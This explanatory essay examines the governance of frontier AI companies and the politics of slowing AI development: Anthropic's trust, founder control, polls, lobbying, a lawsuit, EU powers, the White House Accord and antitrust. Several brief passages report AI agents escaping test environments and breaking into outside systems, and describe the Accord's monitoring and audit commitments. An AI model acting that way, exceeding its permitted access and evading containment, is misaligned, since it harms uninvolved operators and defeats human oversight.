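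Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. Zinner adds that they must first notify the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. The notice gives management a chance to object before an appointment, but no veto. Nasdaq normally expects a nominating committee to be independent, but it exempts companies that one holder controls, and the trust's power over the board puts Anthropic in that category.

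Anthropic's shareholders have always been able to override the company's trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by the company's advisers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a "failsafe" that lets a supermajority of shareholders change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful and the company gained experience with the arrangement.

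As loops pointed out, Anthropic's charter contained no such override in early October 2026. It allowed the trust's special share to become an ordinary one only with the trust's consent, so any way of dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was secret. Anthropic published the agreement with its prospectus later that month. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets it as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them.

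If that reading is right, outside shareholders can't remove this check on their own, but the people the trust is supposed to check can. A chief executive in conflict with the trust would have to persuade the staff, as Altman effectively did at OpenAI without any formal procedure. Employees also lose their special shares if they go to work for a rival, according to Rijo. A researcher who resigned over safety and joined another developer would have no say in such a vote.

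### A disputed release, step by step

Suppose Anthropic's chief executive wants to release a model in two weeks, but the company's safety researchers think it needs three more months of testing.

1. The executives decide first. The trustees cannot simply forbid the release, because the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, explains.
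2. The researchers could take their concerns to the board's safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose both of them, by loops's account, and either could bring the matter to the full board.
3. The board can order a delay or dismiss the chief executive. If all seven seats are full, the four directors chosen by the trust can outvote the other three.
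4. If one of the trust's seats is empty and the board splits three against three, the release goes ahead. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive breaks a tie as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest.
5. If the trust's own directors support the release, the trustees can replace them. Finding a new director in two weeks would be difficult, although the board could still withdraw the model afterwards.
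6. The founders can't dismiss the trust's four directors. They can replace the other three, appeal to the staff, or try to override the trust with the employees' votes.

The empty seat in the fourth step is real. Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. For about five months, the trust had chosen only half of the sitting directors, although it had the right to choose a majority of the board. If the trust had expected to overrule the chief executive, it would probably have hurried to fill the seat. Zinner also notes that one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval, which could slow a replacement.

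Everyone else has less influence over this release. Public shareholders can sell their shares or sue. Amazon and Google can't vote on it, but Amazon, a nonvoting shareholder, took its concerns about a model to the White House in June 2026.

The rules are much better at protecting a chief executive who wants to wait than at restraining one who wants to race. If Amodei postponed a model for a year and the share price halved, angry shareholders couldn't replace him, because the founders and the trust together elect every director. A rival bidder couldn't buy control either.

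### Founder control elsewhere

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has about 61% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. Musk also controls SpaceX through shares with extra votes. Before the company merged with xAI, he held about 42% of its shares and 79% of its votes, according to filings with the US telecommunications regulator. Neither company has a body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation, so the founder could soon remove a director who tried to restrain him.

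Google DeepMind has no shareholders of its own. Its head, Demis Hassabis, reports to Alphabet's chief executive, who answers to Alphabet's board. The Google co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half of Alphabet's shareholder votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, partly because they didn't want a single company to control very powerful AI. Google ended those talks in 2021, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Hassabis has said that he would favour a pause if every competitor paused, but he could only recommend that decision, not make it alone.

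| Company | Who could order a slowdown against the chief executive's wishes | Who could then stop it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, or the foundation's safety committee in the case of a release | The foundation, by replacing the company's directors |
| Anthropic | Four of the seven directors | The trust, by replacing its directors, or the founders and employees by overriding the trust |
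| Meta | The board in theory | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX | The board in theory | Musk |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's board or chief executive | Page and Brin together |

One advantage of control by one person is that Zuckerberg or Musk could agree to slow development and do so the same day. But a rival would have to trust him not to change his mind, because no colleague could make him keep the agreement. A promise backed by an independent board might last longer, if the board would enforce it.

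Investors have accepted this loss of control with little resistance. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. These returns help explain why funds buy shares that carry too few votes to overrule the founders. They don't prove that founder control improves results, because the most promising companies are in the best position to demand it.

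### Pressure that needs no votes

OpenAI's directors had all the votes in 2023 and still lost, so formal control does not always decide who prevails. A company that must soon raise money has to listen to investors whatever its charter provides. OpenAI was struggling to complete a funding round in late 2026. Anthropic can disappoint investors for now because, by Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, it had $131 billion on hand before it listed. Together with the proceeds of the share sale, that would cover about three and a half years of its computing commitments at the rate now due, though new commitments will shorten that period. According to the Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), the company will probably spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it uses up billions.

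Company leaders may find it harder to disappoint employees. If the estimated $232 billion that Anthropic's employees held at the listing all belonged to its 5,300 or so current staff, the average holding would be about $44 million, and a 10% fall in the share price would cost the average employee $4.4 million. The real distribution is surely very unequal. Many employees joined because they worry about AI, and hundreds of people at frontier developers signed the statement asking for tools to slow the field, but nobody knows how they would vote if a specific delay threatened their savings.

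Suppliers can apply pressure through contracts. Rijo found that Google could make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, though Google later paid part of its funding early. If postponing a model held back revenue, Anthropic could therefore lose funding as well as sales. Broadcom's notes, which cover up to $42 billion of rent for chips, normally carry 9% interest, but carry 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. On the full amount, the difference would be about $1.7 billion a year. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell how long a delay would make it miss them.

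Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita, drawing on OpenAI's crisis, argued in a 2023 essay for *Harvard Business Review* that an unusual corporate structure cannot by itself remove the profit motive, because the people inside it still need capital and many of them still own shares. He also expects investors to press Anthropic if safety decisions hurt profits.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described in 2017 how shareholders who care about more than money can still push a company towards profit, a process they called amoral drift. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 if it is careful and $110 if it is reckless. A bidder who plans to be reckless offers $105. Someone with 100 shares gains $500 by selling, and one small shareholder's refusal would hardly affect whether the bid succeeds. Each shareholder therefore sells, although most would have chosen care in a shareholder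 vote.

Anthropic's structure blocks this kind of takeover because the founders' majority can't be bought on the stock market. But shareholders could still sell after a cautious decision and drive down the share price. That would reduce the founders' wealth and make shares less useful for recruiting researchers, so competitors could hire them more easily. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the company's governance for similar reasons.

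### Critics of the trust and Anthropic's reply

The oldest complaint about the trust was its secrecy. Four days before Anthropic publicly filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, described the trust as an opaque body that could fill the board and block important decisions under undisclosed rules. Anthropic largely answered the complaint by publishing the trust agreement, but it did so three years after announcing the trust, when it wanted to sell shares.

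Mowshowitz criticizes the makeup of the trust, which he thinks looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic describes it as a group with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four trustees made a career in AI safety research. They would depend on the company's staff or outside evaluators to tell them that a model was dangerous. Experience running large institutions could still matter a great deal in a crisis, and Bernanke has made decisions under far more pressure than most AI researchers have.

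Accountability is another difficulty, because the trustees choose their own successors and decide each year whether to renew one another's terms. A majority could drop a colleague who kept objecting to releases. Anthropic responds in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that directors of a public benefit corporation are allowed to serve the public but no one holds them to it, and that the trust fills this gap. Anthropic (2026) also stresses that the trustees are independent of management and investors. Unlike most directors, they gain nothing when the share price rises.

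In the prospectus, the company defends the seven founders' extra votes by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This is a reasonable argument against giving control to stock market investors, but a weaker one for letting the founders and their employees override the trust, because the trust is most useful if the founders themselves neglect the mission.

The 2023 account of the trust called it a "modest experiment", and it has produced few results so far. Anthropic's delay of a training run in November isn't one of them, because management appears to have wanted the delay. A clearer test would be a release that the chief executive supported and the trust's directors refused. The published rules suggest that those directors would win the vote if all four seats were filled. But OpenAI's rules also allowed its board to dismiss Altman, and his dismissal in November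 2023 lasted only four days.

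## What the public wants and what power it has

A few dozen people could slow an AI company down from inside, as founders, directors or trustees. Everyone else can influence the pace only through elections, courts and regulators.

### Who bears the costs and who gets the benefits

Accidents can harm people who never use AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into services whose operators had not agreed to take part in a test. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI developer Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade, Axios reported.

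Many people are more worried about work. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, said his main concern was losing his own job to self-driving trucks. A poll of expectations can't show how many jobs will disappear. But a driver who loses his job loses most of his income, while millions of customers each gain only a little from cheaper deliveries.

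AI also raises demand for electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and projected that their use would more than double by 2030. If a utility builds power plants and lines to serve data centres, local households may pay part of the cost through their bills.

Pension funds and index funds also expose ordinary savers to the race. Axios wrote in the summer of 2026 that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to AI. If those shares fell by half and nothing else changed, a $100,000 pension that tracked the whole market would lose $20,000. Axios also wrote that the same shares made up a third of US wealth, which would mean a loss of about 17% of the country's wealth. But shares of every kind make up close to a third of Americans' wealth, so the figure may cover all shares. In that case, the loss would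 be about 7%.

The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of US households own close to nine-tenths of all shares, so they would bear most of the dollar losses if share prices fell. Someone about to retire on a modest pension could still suffer more from a smaller loss. Savers don't clearly benefit from either faster or more cautious AI development, because either a slowdown or a serious accident could lower share prices.

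Competition also has benefits. It has pushed prices down, as xAI's cuts and the cheap open models show, and more people now use AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of US adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, while the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%. Discovery has also sped up. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize.

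Most of these benefits come from AI itself, so a slower race would delay them without cancelling them. The harm from a delay depends on who is waiting. If progress slowed by two years, a patient could die before a cure arrived, while someone waiting for a better chatbot would lose little.

Americans see low-paid workers as most at risk from AI and expect high earners and technology giants to benefit, according to TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*, which draws on a YouGov poll.

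### What polls say about speed and trust

The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 US adults in late September 2026 about the speed of AI development in the United States. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The interviews took place about two weeks after Amodei and Altman had called for caution, which may have affected the answers.

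However, similar results came from earlier polls, including a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and a May poll by YouGov (2026).

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | – | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

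Among people who chose one of the three speeds, 75% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 65% in the AP-NORC poll. The overall results seem almost identical because Pew also let people say they were not sure. Either some people had changed their minds since February, or people without a firm opinion tend to choose the middle answer when a pollster doesn't offer them "not sure". In both polls, very few Americans wanted AI to develop faster.

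The gap between the parties over the pace of AI may have grown during the year. In a YouGov poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll in September, the figures were 76% and 54%. President Trump spoke against a slowdown between the two polls, which may have persuaded some Republicans. But the pollsters asked different questions, so the comparison can't establish that the gap grew or that Trump influenced it.

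Using AI does not seem to remove people's doubts about it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about one in four adults used chatbots every day, yet more people expected AI to have a negative effect on them and on society than a positive one.

No institution has much of the public's trust to handle AI. Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, and 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job.

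### What people would give up for a slower pace

A person who says AI is moving too fast may want a ten-year pause or only a few more weeks of testing. The question about speed doesn't include the downsides of slowing down, so the answer doesn't show what that person would give up for slower development.

AP-NORC also asked how important several government aims were. About eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. People rated each aim separately and could call all of them very important, so the answers don't show which aim they would give up.

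When Fox News asked voters to choose, eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Because the poll made voters choose, it is better evidence that caution matters more to people than the contest with China, although "careful" is an appealing word and the question didn't say what careful development would sacrifice.

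In a Politico poll reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% of people said they would support a new data centre in their area. Support dropped to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bill and to 12% if it added $50, so the first $5 reduced support more than the next $45. Many people's opinions about AI could change just as quickly if a slowdown cost them money.

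A pollster could ask whether people would wait two more years for new medicines, or accept a 10% fall in their pension, if that halved the chance of a major AI accident. But nobody knows how much a slowdown would reduce the danger, so respondents would be judging invented numbers. All these polls also leave out people in other countries, who share the risks of American AI.

### Elections and the industry's political money

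Majorities often fail to get the policy they prefer. One reason, the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), is that a small group with much at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule to slow AI would be worth $10 to each of 170 million Americans, or $1.7 billion in total. Few of them would spend a day campaigning for $10. But an investor who owned 1% of OpenAI at its spring valuation would lose $170 million if the rule lowered the company's value by 2%, and so would have good reason to hire lobbyists.

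The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI and xAI, was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025. So was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections as long as it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. Leading the Future supports candidates of both parties and favours light national AI rules over separate state laws. It said it had raised $125 million in 2025.

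Meta had committed about $65 million to its own committees by February 2026, mainly for state elections, according to the *New York Times*. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. AI companies and their investors funded both sides of the debate over AI rules, but the side that wanted lighter rules had far more money.

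Political donations probably give venture investors more influence over the pace than their shareholdings do. A firm that owns 1% of OpenAI can't order it to speed up, but it can help elect legislators who won't make any company slow down. Andreessen Horowitz also owns stakes in many small companies that would find strict rules expensive, so its donations don't prove that it wants a faster race at the frontier.

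The Democrats won the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Two days later AI shares fell sharply, and Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* reported that investors worried, among other things, that the result might slow data centre construction. The change of majority is weak evidence of whether the industry's political spending worked, because Leading the Future had supported both parties.

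Counting how many of a super PAC's candidates won doesn't show whether its money changed the results. A committee that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning will see about 38 win even if its money has no effect. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz also helped fund, spent about $40 million in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown lost by less than four points, but Donald Trump won the state by eleven, so Brown might have lost anyway. Other legislators may still conclude that opposing an industry puts their seats at risk, and vote in its favor before anyone spends money against them.

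Companies can also lobby against rules that resemble the ones they ask for in public. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts. Around the same time, OpenAI's leaders were calling for more outside restraint. A company can support audits in general and oppose a badly written bill, so the accusation matters only if OpenAI also resisted well-written bills.

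Voters who wanted a slowdown had little reason to expect one soon from the Trump administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. In the AP-NORC poll that month, 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved.

### A lawsuit to stop development, and Europe's powers

People who lose in politics can go to court. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. They cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

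California's main law of this kind lets a judge order a company to stop an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice. To sue, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice, which is hard to show for a disaster that has not happened. The companies can also argue that Congress should set national technology policy. A judge therefore seems unlikely to order a complete halt.

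An order against all five would, however, slow the main American rivals at the same time, which no company can do alone. None would have to fear another of the five pulling ahead, though Chinese developers could continue. Even a suit that fails may produce useful evidence. If it gets far enough, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents such as release schedules and safety test records, which would help show whether companies shorten testing in response to rivals.

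Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, about what OpenAI lost every ten days in its worst reported quarter of 2026. The threat of losing European customers therefore probably matters more than the fine.

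Reuters reported in December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, Europe can keep a dangerous product off its market but can do little about accidents during its development. The law also sets no limit on how fast a company may develop models, and a developer could release one outside Europe first.

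### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The US government responded to the AI break-ins mainly with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of six companies: Amodei of Anthropic, Brockman of OpenAI, Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk of xAI, Pichai of Google and Huang of Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

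According to reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg wrote the first draft of the accord after talking with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. Huang helped find support for it. The heads of a frontier developer and of the industry's main chip supplier thus helped design the rules for their own companies. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text, but neither company signed.

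Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes much of the document, lists what each company must do:

- Monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure they don't hack other systems.
- Give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check the same things.
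- Name an independent committee of the board of directors to receive the reports and see that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Date | What each company agreed to |
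|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The Accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The wording about the board meeting is especially weak, since The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim to" hold it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no penalties. A company that falsely told customers it had kept the Accord might still face a case for deceiving them.

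Nothing in the Accord limits how fast a company develops AI. A company can satisfy every item while training larger models, releasing them sooner and handing more of its research to AI, so Gan expects the Accord to have little effect on the race. Stricter controls could still slow a company indirectly, as OpenAI's did when the company paused some training for two weeks in the summer.

The outside auditor is the most useful part if it is free to report bad news. But the company chooses the auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder has enough votes to replace that board.

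The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed the text was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The text allows either reading because it mentions that laws might follow one day.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

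Six companies that meet regularly could in principle discuss slowing down as well as safety standards, but talks about slowing down would be legally dangerous in the United States. Courts treat agreements between competitors to limit output as among the most serious violations of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. A company can face a fine of $100 million or more, and an executive can go to prison for up to ten years. Customers can sue for three times their losses.

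Under US antitrust law, a good motive is a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law doesn't allow competitors to decide for themselves that competition is harmful. AI companies that agreed to delay their models for the public's safety would be making much the same argument.

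Courts have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969, the Department of Justice accused the main American car companies of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The companies settled without admitting it. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies that agreed on a pace of development could similarly agree to do less safety work than each would have done alone.

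Some kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Companies may jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would slow them all down. They may usually develop safety standards together if the process is open and the standards don't serve to exclude competitors or hide an agreement on output. Any company may also slow down on its own and announce it. Slowing down becomes risky when one company promises to wait if another does, the promise that makes pacing possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

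Government authorisation would help only if it had a legal basis. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune merely because officials knew of and approved their plan to support prices. By that reasoning, a president's signature on a voluntary pledge would not protect companies that used the pledge to limit output.

| What the government does | What it changes for the companies |
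|---|---|
| Encourages a slowdown informally | Nothing, as the law stands |
| Issues a Department of Justice letter saying it doesn't plan to sue | Makes a federal case unlikely, but customers and states can still sue |
| Approves a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Gives companies a defence for what they do within the agreement |
| Passes a law that exempts a pacing agreement | Removes the risk under US antitrust law, within the limits that Congress sets |
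| Orders all companies to slow down | Makes an agreement between them unnecessary |

The Defense Production Act is the quickest of the stronger options because it already exists. Officials used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to let suppliers of medical equipment coordinate. Before an agreement can take effect, the attorney general must find that no plan with less effect on competition would achieve the same purpose. The agreement must also serve national defence, which the law defines broadly, but a court could still decide that a slowdown of commercial AI falls outside that definition. American approval would not bind the European Commission, which could apply its own competition law to companies that sell in Europe.

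The risk of violating antitrust law is a real reason for companies not to agree on a pace of development. It is also an excuse, because antitrust law doesn't prevent them from drafting an exemption together and asking Congress to pass it.

### Who should decide how fast AI develops

The main argument for letting elected bodies set the pace of AI development is that people who bear a risk should have some say in it. A legislature can also bind every domestic developer at once, tax the winners to compensate people who lose their jobs, and change its rules after an election. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. In June 2026 it proposed a federal framework that would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). But a company that writes the first draft of a law can influence it more than a voter can, and people outside the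 United States can't vote for Congress.

Defenders of private decision-making answer that no central body knows enough to set the right speed for AI development. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that useful knowledge is scattered among many people, who can act on it faster than a planner can collect it. If one company makes a mistake, its rivals can try something else, but a regulator's mistake affects every company. Central control could also put very powerful AI in the hands of whoever wins the next election.

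The argument has influenced American policy. In June 2026, Trump signed an order letting the government look at frontier models before their release. Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, welcomed that the order rejected mandatory licences and cut the preview period from up to 90 days in a draft to up to 30. The same source also quotes a warning that secret thresholds would keep researchers from knowing whether the order covered their work. That objection applies to one badly designed form of public control more than to public control in general.

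The two sides disagree mainly about whether mistakes stay small. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) points out that when any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides. If six developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 47% (1 − 0.9⁶). A single regulator would do better even if it made the same mistake 40% of the time.

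For a useful and harmless model, the result is reversed. If each of six developers has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that all six reject it is one in a million, while a regulator with the same error rate would block it one time in ten. In practice, developers read the same research and use similar tests, so their mistakes would overlap and the gap between them and the regulator would be smaller for both harmful and harmless models. Still, the example suggests that private decisions suit products whose failures a company can repair, while public approval suits models whose failure could harm everyone at once.

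A law could follow that division by requiring approval only for the most dangerous models and leaving prices, ordinary products and smaller models to the market. To decide which models were dangerous enough, officials would need information that developers now largely keep to themselves.
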